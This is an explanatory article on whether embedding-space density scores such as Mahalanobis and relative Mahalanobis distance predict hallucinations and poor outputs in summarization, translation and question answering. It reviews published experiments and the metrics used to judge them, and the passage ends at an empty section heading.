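# Does the novelty of an input in embedding space predict factual errors by language models?

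## What a density score measures and what counts as a factual error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summarizers, sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose. Researchers usually call these falsehoods hallucinations. Because the wording gives readers little reason for doubt, much research looks for warning signs inside the model. One candidate is novelty. When a model processes a text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A density score measures how far an embedding lies from the embeddings of texts that someone has chosen to treat as familiar. The score takes little extra computation because the model already computes the embeddings as it writes its answer. If models err mainly on material unlike the text they were trained on, a high density score should mark the answers that need checking.

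The idea predates language models. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel input as an important potential source of error in neural networks and tested a novelty measure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the distance now in common use to deep image classifiers. In one test, their method detected 90.9 percent of images from another collection, compared with 45.6 percent for the best earlier method, when set to correctly accept 95 percent of familiar images. This result doesn't show whether a language model's answers are more often false when its input is unfamiliar, which is harder to test.

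### From a text to a distance

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer of the network then revises these vectors using the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different vector in a passage about rivers than in one about loans. A density score usually needs one vector for the whole text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which brought these scores to summarization, averages the last layer's vectors over all tokens. Its models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, and it computes one average for each. Many newer models have only a decoder. For decoders, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) suggests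 averaging over the tokens the model has generated. This score mixes the novelty of the question with the novelty of the answer.

Averaging also loses information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while strange texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No strange token resembles a familiar one, but both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

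To decide what is near and what is far, researchers take a reference set of texts, run it through the model and fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the resulting embeddings. The Gaussian has a centre μ, which is the average embedding, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding z is then

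MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The MD adds up the squared distance of z from the centre along each independent direction of variation, after dividing each by the reference set's variance in that direction. Strictly, this makes it a squared distance. Under the fitted Gaussian, half the MD equals the negative logarithm of the probability density at z, up to a constant, which is why it is called a "density score".

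A two-dimensional example shows the effect of dividing by the variance. The reference set is centred at the origin, with variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so it forms a wide, flat cloud. Point A, at (2, 0), has an MD of 2²/4 = 1, and point B, at (0, 1), has an MD of 1²/0.25 = 4. B is half as far from the centre as A in ordinary distance but counts as four times as novel, because the reference texts vary much more horizontally than vertically.

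Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of directions, and most of them may have nothing to do with what makes a text unusual. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this with two similar image collections. The foreign images differed from the familiar ones along the 120 directions of greatest variance. Along all the others the two collections looked alike, but those directions still added to the total and drowned the difference. Their remedy was to subtract a second distance, measured to a more general Gaussian:

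RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

This relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) cancels out features that are equally common or uncommon under both Gaussians. For the images, MD was the distance to the nearest class of familiar images, and MD₀ was the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images together. Subtracting MD₀ raised the AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, from about 0.75 to 0.81. Ren, Luo and colleagues adapted the idea to text, which comes without class labels, by measuring MD₀ to a separate and much broader background set. For summarization, this set was a large sample of web pages.

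Suppose the background in the example is also centred at the origin, with variance 4 in both directions. A's background distance is 1, so its RMD is 1 − 1 = 0. B's background distance is 0.25, so its RMD is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. B is the kind of text found on the web at large but rarely in the reference set. If A moves to (20, 0), its MD rises to 100, but its RMD stays at 0 because its background distance also rises to 100. RMD therefore measures which of two sets a text resembles more, and a text unlike either can still get a low score. The two Gaussians in this example assign equal density where RMD is the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.8, rather than where it is 0.

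How well the score works depends on how well a Gaussian describes the embeddings. Lee and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to each class of image. They justified this by arguing that a standard image classifier makes the same predictions as a model built from such Gaussians with a shared covariance. Text generators have no classes, so researchers usually fit a single Gaussian to all the embeddings. *Rainproof* (2022) objects that the embeddings in translation models form several clusters. The centre of a single Gaussian can then fall in the empty space between clusters, where a text unlike any of the reference texts would get the lowest score. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports a different failure in image models, where the length of the embedding vector distorts the distance.

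The choice of reference set matters even more than the shape fitted to it. Ren, Luo and colleagues used 10,000 examples from the BBC articles on which they had trained their summarizer, so distance from the reference set was also distance from that training data. General-purpose models have learned from far more text than anyone can collect for such a fit. Vashurin and colleagues used 1,000 examples from the training portion of each test dataset. A low score then means that a trivia question resembles others from the same collection, but it doesn't show how well the model knows the subject. A thousand texts are also too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for Mistral 7B, one of the models they tested, without a correction, because its embeddings contain 4,096 numbers. Some researchers restrict the reference set to correct answers, which changes the meaning of the distance again.

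### Why scarce data should mean unreliable answers

The case for density scores is that training adjusts a network until its outputs fit the examples it receives. This restricts what the network can compute for inputs close to those examples, but training never corrected its outputs for inputs far from them, so there is no reason to expect those outputs to be good. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), a study of medical scans, therefore calls distance from the training data a reliable signal of bad performance.

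Statisticians express the same idea by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when a question is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a finding that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the input data, both for a family of regression models and for multi-layer neural networks. Ren, Luo and colleagues applied the distinction to text. They used embedding distance to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable an output is under the model that produced it, to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Hofmann and colleagues (2026) write that unusual prompts carry high epistemic uncertainty and that many researchers attribute hallucination to uncertainty.

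Even supporters of density scores acknowledge their limits. The scores rely on distance between embeddings tracking distance in meaning, which *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) treats as an ideal that must be built into a network by special design. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library for comparing uncertainty scores, notes that density scores capture only epistemic uncertainty and so cannot identify familiar but ambiguous inputs.

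For factual questions, the argument also assumes that a model that has seen plenty of text near a question should be reliable on that question. This is its weakest assumption. It holds where a common rule connects the cases, as in arithmetic, where someone who has worked through thousands of additions can do a new one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes such systematic facts from arbitrary ones, whose truth nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing thousands of other people's birthdays doesn't help you work out a new one.

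Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) quantify this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. This result depends on how often the training data contained a particular fact, not on how much similar text surrounded it. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 a very ordinary question, the date of Kalai's birthday, three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

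"Unfamiliar" covers at least three situations, which should affect a density score quite differently. An unusual style or topic, such as a chat transcript given to a model trained on news, changes most of the tokens and moves the average a long way. An unusual name changes only a few tokens, which may shift the average noticeably in a short question but will barely move it in a 500-token article. A fact rarely seen in training need not change the input at all. Questions about the birthdays of two people with equally common names can have nearly identical embeddings, even if one date appeared a thousand times in the training data and the other once. A score computed from the input can reflect that difference only if the model's vectors for the names encode it, which has to be tested by experiment.

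### Falsehoods, unfaithful summaries and poor writing

A factual error is a false statement about the world that is presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in a similar sense, to mean a plausible falsehood. Hofmann and colleagues use the word for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the prompt, so an output can easily be a hallucination in one sense but not the other.

If an article reports that a bridge in Lyon has closed, a summary that adds that Lyon lies on the Rhône is true but unfaithful, because the article never mentions the river. If the article gives the wrong closing date and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but contains a factual error. A summary can also be accurate and faithful but still bad, because it repeats itself or dwells on a trivial detail. Ren, Luo and colleagues report that their BBC-trained summarizer often produced the sentence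 "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN. That sentence may well have been true, but Hofmann and colleagues cite it as an example of how unfamiliar prompts lead to erroneous outputs and hallucination.

Automatic measures of quality blur these distinctions further. ROUGE-L scores an output by the word sequences it shares with a model answer, and Vashurin and colleagues point out that an answer differing from the correct one only by a "not" would still score well. They prefer AlignScore, in which a second language model judges whether one text supports another. AlignScore measures different things depending on which texts it compares. For trivia questions, Vashurin and colleagues compare the output with the known correct answer, which comes close to checking truth. For summaries, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares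 the output with the source document, which checks faithfulness. Two columns with the same label in one results table can therefore measure different kinds of error. Ren, Luo and colleagues hired people to grade summaries from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), so novelty could be linked to those grades even if none of the summaries contained a false statement.

### Four combinations, and how experiments count them

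A model can give a right or wrong output for both familiar and novel inputs. Novelty predicts factual errors only if the model is wrong more often on novel inputs than on familiar ones.

| Input and output | Illustration | What prediction from novelty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | The capital of France, correctly named | The great majority of familiar inputs |
| Familiar, wrong | A plainly worded question about an obscure person's birthday, answered with an invented date | Few cases, since each one is an error without a warning |
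| Novel, right | An easy sum in a bizarre format, correctly solved | Few cases, since each one is a false alarm |
| Novel, wrong | A question in the jargon of an unfamiliar trade, answered falsely | A clearly larger share of novel inputs than errors are of familiar ones |

Errors on novel questions do not by themselves show that novelty predicts errors. Suppose a model answers 100 familiar and 100 novel questions and gets 30 wrong in each group. The density score does not help predict these errors, because the error rate is the same in both groups. If the model instead gets 10 familiar and 50 novel questions wrong, the score does help, although the model answers half the novel questions correctly and one in six of its errors is on a familiar question.

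Since density scores are continuous, experiments seldom sort inputs into two groups like this. Instead, they test how well the ranking by novelty matches the ranking by quality, mostly using three measures.

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two wrong answers have density scores of 5 and 2, and two right answers have 3 and 1, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (5 against 3, 5 against 1, 2 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The meaning of an AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. When Ren, Luo and colleagues report AUROCs for density scores, the positives are texts from a different dataset. A figure near 1 therefore means that the score is good at detecting such texts, but doesn't show whether it predicts errors. Vashurin and colleagues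 add that when quality is graded on a scale, researchers have to pick a threshold between good and bad to compute AUROC, and that they have picked it quite arbitrarily in the literature.

Kendall's tau doesn't require a threshold. It takes every pair of outputs, counts the pairs that two measures put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders and divides by the total. Researchers often flip the sign of the density score so that a positive tau means more novelty goes with lower quality. For example, two news summaries might have RMDs of −2 and −1 and ratings of 4 and 5, while two chat summaries have RMDs of 3 and 4 and ratings of 1 and 2. In all four pairs that match a news summary with a chat summary, the more novel text has the lower-rated summary. In the other two pairs it has the higher-rated one, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Within either dataset alone,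 tau is −1. A pooled correlation, computed over several merged datasets, can therefore be positive simply because one dataset is both more novel and harder than another.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks what a user would gain by acting on the score. Discard the most uncertain outputs one by one, record the average quality of those that remain, and take the area under the resulting curve. Then compare that area with what random discarding and perfect discarding would achieve:

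PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random).

PRR can be computed for the four answers in the AUROC example, with quality 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Discarding none, one, two and three answers in order of density score leaves average qualities of 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1. Random discarding would leave 0.5 throughout, and perfect discarding would leave 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1. If the area is the mean of the four values, it is 0.67 for the density score, 0.5 for random discarding and 0.79 for perfect discarding. The PRR is about 0.57, which is the density score's gain over random discarding as a fraction of the gain from perfect discarding. Random discarding has a PRR of 0 by definition, and a score that discards good answers first has a negative PRR. PRR also works with graded quality, so it suits summaries as well as trivia.

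*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested uncertainty scores other than density on 539 questions written to have exactly one correct answer. Sequence probability, the probability a model gives to the whole text it produced, reached an average PRR of 0.58 across five models. On matched questions with several acceptable answers, it fell to 0.42, so the type of question can change PRR considerably even with the same scoring method.

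The PRR also depends on when discarding stops. *Why Don't You Know?* stops after discarding 75 percent of the outputs and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* after 50 percent, both on the grounds that nobody would discard more in practice. In the four-answer example, stopping after two discards instead of three lowers the PRR from 0.57 to 0.25, with the same answers and scores.

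## A news summarizer given unfamiliar articles and chats

The best early evidence for density scores comes from a September 2022 experiment by Ren and colleagues. They further trained PEGASUS, a summarization model that Google had published two years earlier, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles paired with one-sentence summaries. They then gave it articles from other news publishers, personal stories from Reddit and chat transcripts, and tested whether density scores could identify the unfamiliar texts and whether the same scores could identify the poor summaries.

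At the time of the experiment, developers often trained a separate model for each task, so "familiar" meant similar to XSum. The scores easily distinguished most unfamiliar texts from familiar ones. How well they distinguished poor summaries from good ones depends on whether the datasets are analyzed together or one at a time.

### How the scores were built

The input score is the RMD of the article's encoder embedding, with 10,000 BBC articles as the reference set and 10,000 web pages as the background.

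The output score needed two more Gaussians. For the reference set, the researchers ran summaries written by BBC journalists through the decoder to get embeddings. For the background set, they used summaries that PEGASUS wrote for the web pages, so they didn't have to find human ones. This also sharpened the contrast between the two sets, because a model tends to write badly about unfamiliar pages. A high output RMD can therefore reflect either novelty in the ordinary sense, where a summary is about something the BBC rarely covers, or a resemblance to the bad summaries PEGASUS writes for unfamiliar pages.

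Because MD is a measure of log density, RMD amounts to a statement about odds:

½ RMD(z) = log [p(z | web) / p(z | BBC)] + constant.

If the two Gaussians had the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in z would cancel and leave a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, computes this kind of sum. Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to tell BBC embeddings from web embeddings, and used its raw output as an alternative score.

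### Recognizing unfamiliar texts

The unfamiliar texts came from five datasets. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom contain news from other publishers, Reddit TIFU contains users' stories about their own mishaps, and ForumSum and SAMSum contain conversations. To check how unfamiliar these texts were, the researchers measured how many words and short phrases each dataset shared with the BBC training articles. The overlap was 7.3 percent for BBC articles held back for testing, 6.2 percent for CNN/Daily Mail and 1.2 percent for SAMSum.

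The table gives the AUROC of each score, with the unfamiliar texts as positives and the held-out BBC articles as negatives. The entailment score comes from a separate model that estimates whether the article supports the summary.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
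| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Entailment score | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |

Even plain MD separates chats from news almost perfectly, because the two are so different. Subtracting the background distance helps more with news from other publishers, raising the AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. Perplexity scored 0.424 on that dataset, worse than guessing, because PEGASUS tended to be more confident when summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles than when summarizing the BBC articles it was trained for.

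Ren and colleagues also ran PEGASUS ten times on each text with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the perplexities. This took more computation but did little better, with an AUROC of 0.497 on CNN/Daily Mail. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) reported in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* that density scores also often beat groups of separately trained models at detecting out-of-domain inputs.

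### Recognizing poor summaries

To measure quality, Ren and colleagues took 100 summaries from each of four datasets, paid three people to rate each summary from 1 to 5, and kept the median rating. The average was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for SAMSum chats. Quality fell as the datasets became less like BBC news, as proponents of density scores would expect.

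Whether a density score can identify individual poor summaries is a separate question. The next table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that a positive value means the score tended to rank better-rated summaries above worse-rated ones.

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All four merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
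| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both RMDs, by regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

With 100 summaries per dataset, a score unrelated to quality would have a tau between about −0.13 and 0.13 95% of the time. Input RMD's tau is well inside that range on three datasets and at its edge on SAMSum. So within BBC articles, CNN/Daily Mail articles or Reddit stories, the input's distance did not detectably predict which summaries people would dislike. Over the merged datasets, however, input RMD's tau is 0.336, higher than perplexity's.

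Ties affect how these numbers should be read. With only five grades, many pairs of summaries get the same rating. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, give a common version of tau that allows for this:

τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)].

Here C and D count the pairs in the same and in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied on only one of the two measures. If 400 ratings were spread evenly over five grades, a score without ties could reach at most about 0.9 on this version, even if it ranked every better summary above every worse one. A tau near 0.4 is still far below that maximum.

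### Where the merged correlation comes from

The correlation rises from almost nothing to 0.336 because of pooling. Suppose there are 50 familiar and 50 novel texts. Within each group, the density score is unrelated to summary quality, but every novel text has a worse summary than every familiar one. The 100 texts form 4,950 pairs. In the 2,450 pairs within a group, correct and incorrect orderings cancel out. The other 2,500 pairs each contain one novel and one familiar text, and the score orders all of them correctly. Tau is therefore 2,500/4,950, or about 0.5, even though the score cannot rank the texts within either group.

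The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown of the real result. The 400 rated summaries form 79,800 pairs, 60,000 of which join summaries from different datasets. If we ignore ties, the merged tau is the average of the values within and between datasets, weighted by the number of pairs. Input RMD had an average tau of 0.033 within the four datasets, and those pairs make up about a quarter of the total, so they contributed less than 0.01 of the merged tau of 0.336, and nearly all of it came from pairs that cross datasets, such as a BBC article and a chat.

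Output RMD, by contrast, did distinguish better from worse summaries of unfamiliar texts. It averaged 0.19 within the datasets, and its values for CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and SAMSum are too large to attribute easily to chance, although pairs within a dataset contributed only about 0.05 of its merged 0.385. It had an advantage over input RMD because it is computed from the summary itself. A summary that repeats itself or strays from the subject should look unlike a journalist's sentence even when the article is ordinary.

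A pooled correlation also depends on the mixture of texts that researchers choose. If the example had 90 familiar and 10 novel texts, only 900 of the 4,950 pairs would contain one of each, and tau would drop from 0.5 to 0.18 with the same model and the same score. Ren and colleagues rated equal numbers from four datasets, two of them very far from news, which gives differences between datasets a lot of weight.

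The rival classifier provides further evidence that the merged figure mainly reflects the order of the datasets. It was the best detector of unfamiliar input on CNN/Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.997, but its merged tau with the ratings was only 0.233, lower than that of input RMD. The classifier gave largely overlapping scores to other publishers' news and to chats, although the summaries of the news were much better. RMD placed the other publishers' news between the BBC's and the chats, which matched the order of summary quality.

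The pooled figure is still useful to someone who runs a summarizer on text from unknown sources and wants it to withhold summaries that are likely to be bad. When Ren and colleagues discarded summaries in order of a combined score, they removed those of Reddit stories and SAMSum chats first, and kept almost all of those of BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles until about 30 percent of all the summaries were gone. But refusing to summarize anything that looks like a chat would provide much of the same benefit, and neither that rule nor input RMD would help a reader decide which of two BBC summaries to check.

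Perrella and colleagues found the same effect in machine translation, where researchers hold competitions between automatic scorers of translation quality. They trained a scorer that was given only the sentence to be translated, without the translation. Because it had learned which sentences tend to be translated badly, it ranked fourth on Chinese-to-English data from the 2023 competition when they pooled all the translations, ahead of a scorer built on GPT-4. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, it came last and the GPT-4 scorer tied for first.

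That scorer was bound to come last because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. In the summarization experiment, by contrast, input RMD gave each article its own distance, so it could have tracked quality within a dataset, but it did not. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that the 2024 translation competition included blind scorers to check whether its rankings were fair. A test of density scores could include a similar check, such as a score based only on which dataset a text came from.

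### Perplexity under shift

Perplexity's tau fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.186 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.081 on Reddit and 0.068 on SAMSum, while output RMD's rose from 0.053 to 0.314. When Ren and colleagues sorted texts by density score instead of by dataset, they also found that perplexity correlated less with summary quality as the texts became more novel.

This fits the argument that a model is reliable only near its training examples, because perplexity is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Training had fitted those probabilities to how journalists introduce BBC articles, but not to chats.

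Part of the decline may have another cause, because the entailment score's tau also fell, from 0.337 on BBC articles to 0.132 on SAMSum, even though that score doesn't use PEGASUS's probabilities. The separate model that produces this score may have been less reliable on chats. The SAMSum summaries may also have differed less in quality, leaving less to predict, since they averaged 1.9 out of 5 and many must have been about equally bad. The experiment can't separate these explanations with 100 summaries per dataset, but output RMD's rise is more impressive if there was less to predict.

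Because the two scores seemed to fail in different cases, Ren and colleagues combined them in two ways. The simpler method converts each score to a percentile rank and adds the ranks. The other is a linear regression, trained on a tenth of the data to predict how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The merged tau was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for output RMD, 0.415 for the added ranks and 0.422 for the regression. The entailment score, which requires running a second model, reached 0.381.

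This gain over perplexity also holds on average within the four datasets, whereas input RMD's jump came only from pooling them. The added ranks have an average within-dataset tau of 0.25, compared with 0.15 for perplexity and 0.19 for output RMD. The combination beat both of its parts only on CNN/Daily Mail, where it reached 0.350 and neither part exceeded 0.19. It did very slightly worse than perplexity alone on BBC articles and clearly worse than output RMD alone on SAMSum. The combination is therefore a compromise for people who don't know what kind of text they will receive.

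### Legal texts and other translations

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that translates English into French. They trained it on data from a 2015 translation competition and fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 sentence pairs from that data and 100,000 from the web. The test sentences came from news, discussions of news, medicine, law, the Koran, computing, film subtitles and Reddit comments. They measured translation quality with BLEURT, a trained model that compares a translation with one written by a human and scores it from roughly 0 to 1.

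Unexpectedly, none of the nine scores tested separated the legal texts from familiar sentences with an AUROC above 0.511, and input RMD, at 0.389, ranked the legal texts as more familiar than the familiar sentences. Ren and colleagues looked for the reason in the wording and found that 48.8 percent of the different words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, a higher share than for any other test set, including sentences held back from the training collection. The model also translated the legal texts best, with a BLEURT score of 0.781 against 0.674 for the held-back sentences. By contrast, input RMD flagged verses from the Koran with an AUROC of 0.957, and their translations scored lowest, at 0.491.

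For legal text, the density score was a better guide to translation quality than the domain label. A developer who treated legal text as out-of-domain would have discarded the model's best translations. But the score was less useful for the news articles from 2014. Input RMD flagged them with an AUROC of 0.798, yet their translations scored 0.731, also better than the held-back sentences, so novel wording did not always make translations worse.

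Within the separate datasets, density scores predicted translation quality poorly. Input RMD had a tau of 0.147 on the held-back sentences, 0.013 on medical texts and −0.071 on the Koran. Perplexity did better than either RMD on every dataset and on the merged data, where its tau was 0.286, against 0.195 for input RMD and 0.170 for output RMD. Perplexity's tau fell from 0.309 on the held-back sentences to 0.222 on the Koran, but it kept far more of its value under shift than it had in summarization, and its tau rose to 0.341 on Reddit comments. Adding the ranks of perplexity and input RMD raised the merged tau to 0.361. Using a density score alone in place of perplexity therefore looked promising for summarization, but not for translation in the same study.

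### Good summaries and true ones

Raters gave each summary a single score for overall quality. They were told to consider how informative it was, whether it was faithful to the article, and whether its English was fluent and free of repetition. A summary could get a 2 because it invented something, left out the point of the story, or was badly written. Nobody checked the summaries' statements against outside sources.

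The examples that Ren and colleagues print suggest that at least some summaries received low ratings because they were dull or irrelevant. Of the three CNN/Daily Mail articles for which the combined score predicted the worst summaries, one is about a man who fled from the police into a creek, and another is about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. PEGASUS summarized both with its recurring "All images are copyrighted", and both summaries received a 1. Its summary of the third article, about a television drama, was "It's all change in the world of Poldark", which received a 2. These summaries are nearly worthless, but none makes a false claim about the events. The three summaries predicted to be best all received a 4, and PEGASUS had largely copied them from sentences or photo captions in the articles.

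Models can also make frequent errors when they summarize familiar articles. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied summaries of 500 articles from the same BBC collection. Trained annotators marked every statement that the article didn't support, regardless of the summary's general quality. All four models tested had been trained on XSum, so the articles were familiar, yet between 73 and 79 percent of their summaries contained something unsupported. In a further check against sources such as Wikipedia, the annotators judged only 34.7 percent of the best model's summaries to be either faithful or true. The study didn't include PEGASUS, which may have done better.

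The cause lay partly in the training data. An XSum "summary" is the sentence that introduces the article, and journalists often put facts there that they don't repeat below. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9 percent of these human-written sentences too. The journalists' additions were presumably correct, but when the models learned to add details in the same way, more than 90 percent of the details they brought in from outside the article were wrong. *FEQA* (2020) found that two models trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. It also found that people agreed less often about these errors than about errors in summaries closer to the article's wording.

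This creates a problem for output RMD in particular, because its reference set consists of the journalists' introductory sentences. A summary that confidently adds a name, an age or a prison term may lie very close to that set even if the detail is invented, because the journalists' sentences add such details too. The distance can indicate whether a summary sounds like the BBC, but not whether the added detail is true. A high rating doesn't rule out an invented detail either, because a reader who trusts a fluent sentence may overlook it.

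*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) later tested density scores against hallucination instead of overall quality. It compared 46 scores across twelve combinations of four datasets and three models. The hallucinations included statements that a supplied document didn't support, wrong answers to factual questions and failures to notice that a question's subject didn't exist. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations. Sequence probability was strong in some combinations and weak in others. The models were small Llama 2 and Mistral models, already old by 2026, because the researchers needed models whose outputs people had annotated by hand.

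Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density scores failed because a hallucinated response comes from the same model as a correct one, and its embedding need not be unusual for that model. An equally important difference from the BBC experiment is that they fitted the scores on 1,000 training examples from each dataset and tested them on other examples from the same dataset, so there was no gap between news and chat for the scores to detect.

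## Trivia, exam and arithmetic questions put to general-purpose models

Two question-answering experiments show how much the performance of density scores depends on differences between kinds of text. In the first, density scores were better than any rival method at separating a model's usual questions from questions from other sources. The second used them to detect wrong answers to questions from a single dataset, and on trivia they did slightly worse than random guessing.

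### Telling one set of questions from another

Vazhentsev and colleagues put factual questions to a small, 77-million-parameter version of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, which had to answer from memory. Two collections of English questions, Simple Questions and RuBQ, each served in turn as the usual set. The unfamiliar questions were Russian versions of the usual ones, the usual ones with their tokens in random order, or questions from a third collection, Mintaka. The researchers did not train T5 further on any of these collections, so questions counted as "usual" only because the researchers had chosen their collection as the usual set.

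They computed one MD from the encoder's embedding of the question and another from the decoder's embedding of the answer. The methods compared with MD included perplexity and fourteen scores from ensembles, which combine several versions of a model and measure how uncertain their predictions are or how much those predictions differ. The table gives AUROCs with the unfamiliar questions as positives. Its ensemble column shows the best of the fourteen scores for each row, which nobody could have picked in advance.

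| Usual set | Unfamiliar set | MD of question | MD of answer | Best ensemble score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Questions | Russian version | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Simple Questions | Mintaka | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Simple Questions | Scrambled | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| RuBQ | Russian version | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| RuBQ | Mintaka | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
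| RuBQ | Scrambled | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Even with that advantage, the ensembles performed worse than the question's MD in every row, and on Mintaka they were barely better than guessing. In a timing test on RuBQ, the ensemble run took more than two hours, while the MD run took about twelve minutes, including less than a second to compute the distance itself.

The Russian questions show why a score that ignores the model's confidence can be useful. One ensemble score had an AUROC of 0.02 on them, meaning it ranked almost every Russian question as safer than almost every English one. Asked in English for the capital of Romania, T5 answered "Bucharest". Asked in Russian, it produced meaningless fragments of Cyrillic, yet its probabilities indicated greater confidence. The question's MD, rescaled from 0 to 1, was 0.02 in English and 0.94 in Russian. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest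 that a model trained mostly on English defaults to frequent tokens when given Russian text.

None of these AUROCs depends on whether an answer was true. For example, T5 answered the Mintaka question "How many children did Donald Trump have?" with "132,656". The question counted as a positive because it came from Mintaka, and it would still have counted as one if T5 had answered correctly.

Vazhentsev and colleagues checked that the unfamiliar questions were harder, using a larger T5 model. It correctly answered 17.0 percent of the familiar RuBQ questions, 11.6 percent of Mintaka's, 5.3 percent of the scrambled ones and none of the Russian ones. Accuracy fell with every shift, just as summaries got worse when the BBC summarizer was applied to Reddit stories and chats. But the model also got 83 percent of the RuBQ questions wrong, and a score that detects only unfamiliar questions would not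 flag those errors.

A rough calculation shows that detecting a question's origin does little to predict errors here. Suppose a score separates 1,000 RuBQ questions from 1,000 Mintaka questions perfectly but carries no information within either set. At the larger model's accuracies, RuBQ would yield 830 wrong and 170 right answers, and Mintaka 884 wrong and 116 right. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one gives 490,204 pairs. The score would put 150,280 of them in the correct order and 96,280 in the opposite order, and would order the rest at random. Its AUROC would be 1 for origin but only 0.56 for errors. The same calculation gives an AUROC for errors of 0.65 with the scrambled questions and 0.77 with the Russian ones, so the score helps predict errors mainly when the foreign input is so strange that the model can answer almost none of it correctly.

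### Ranking answers within one dataset

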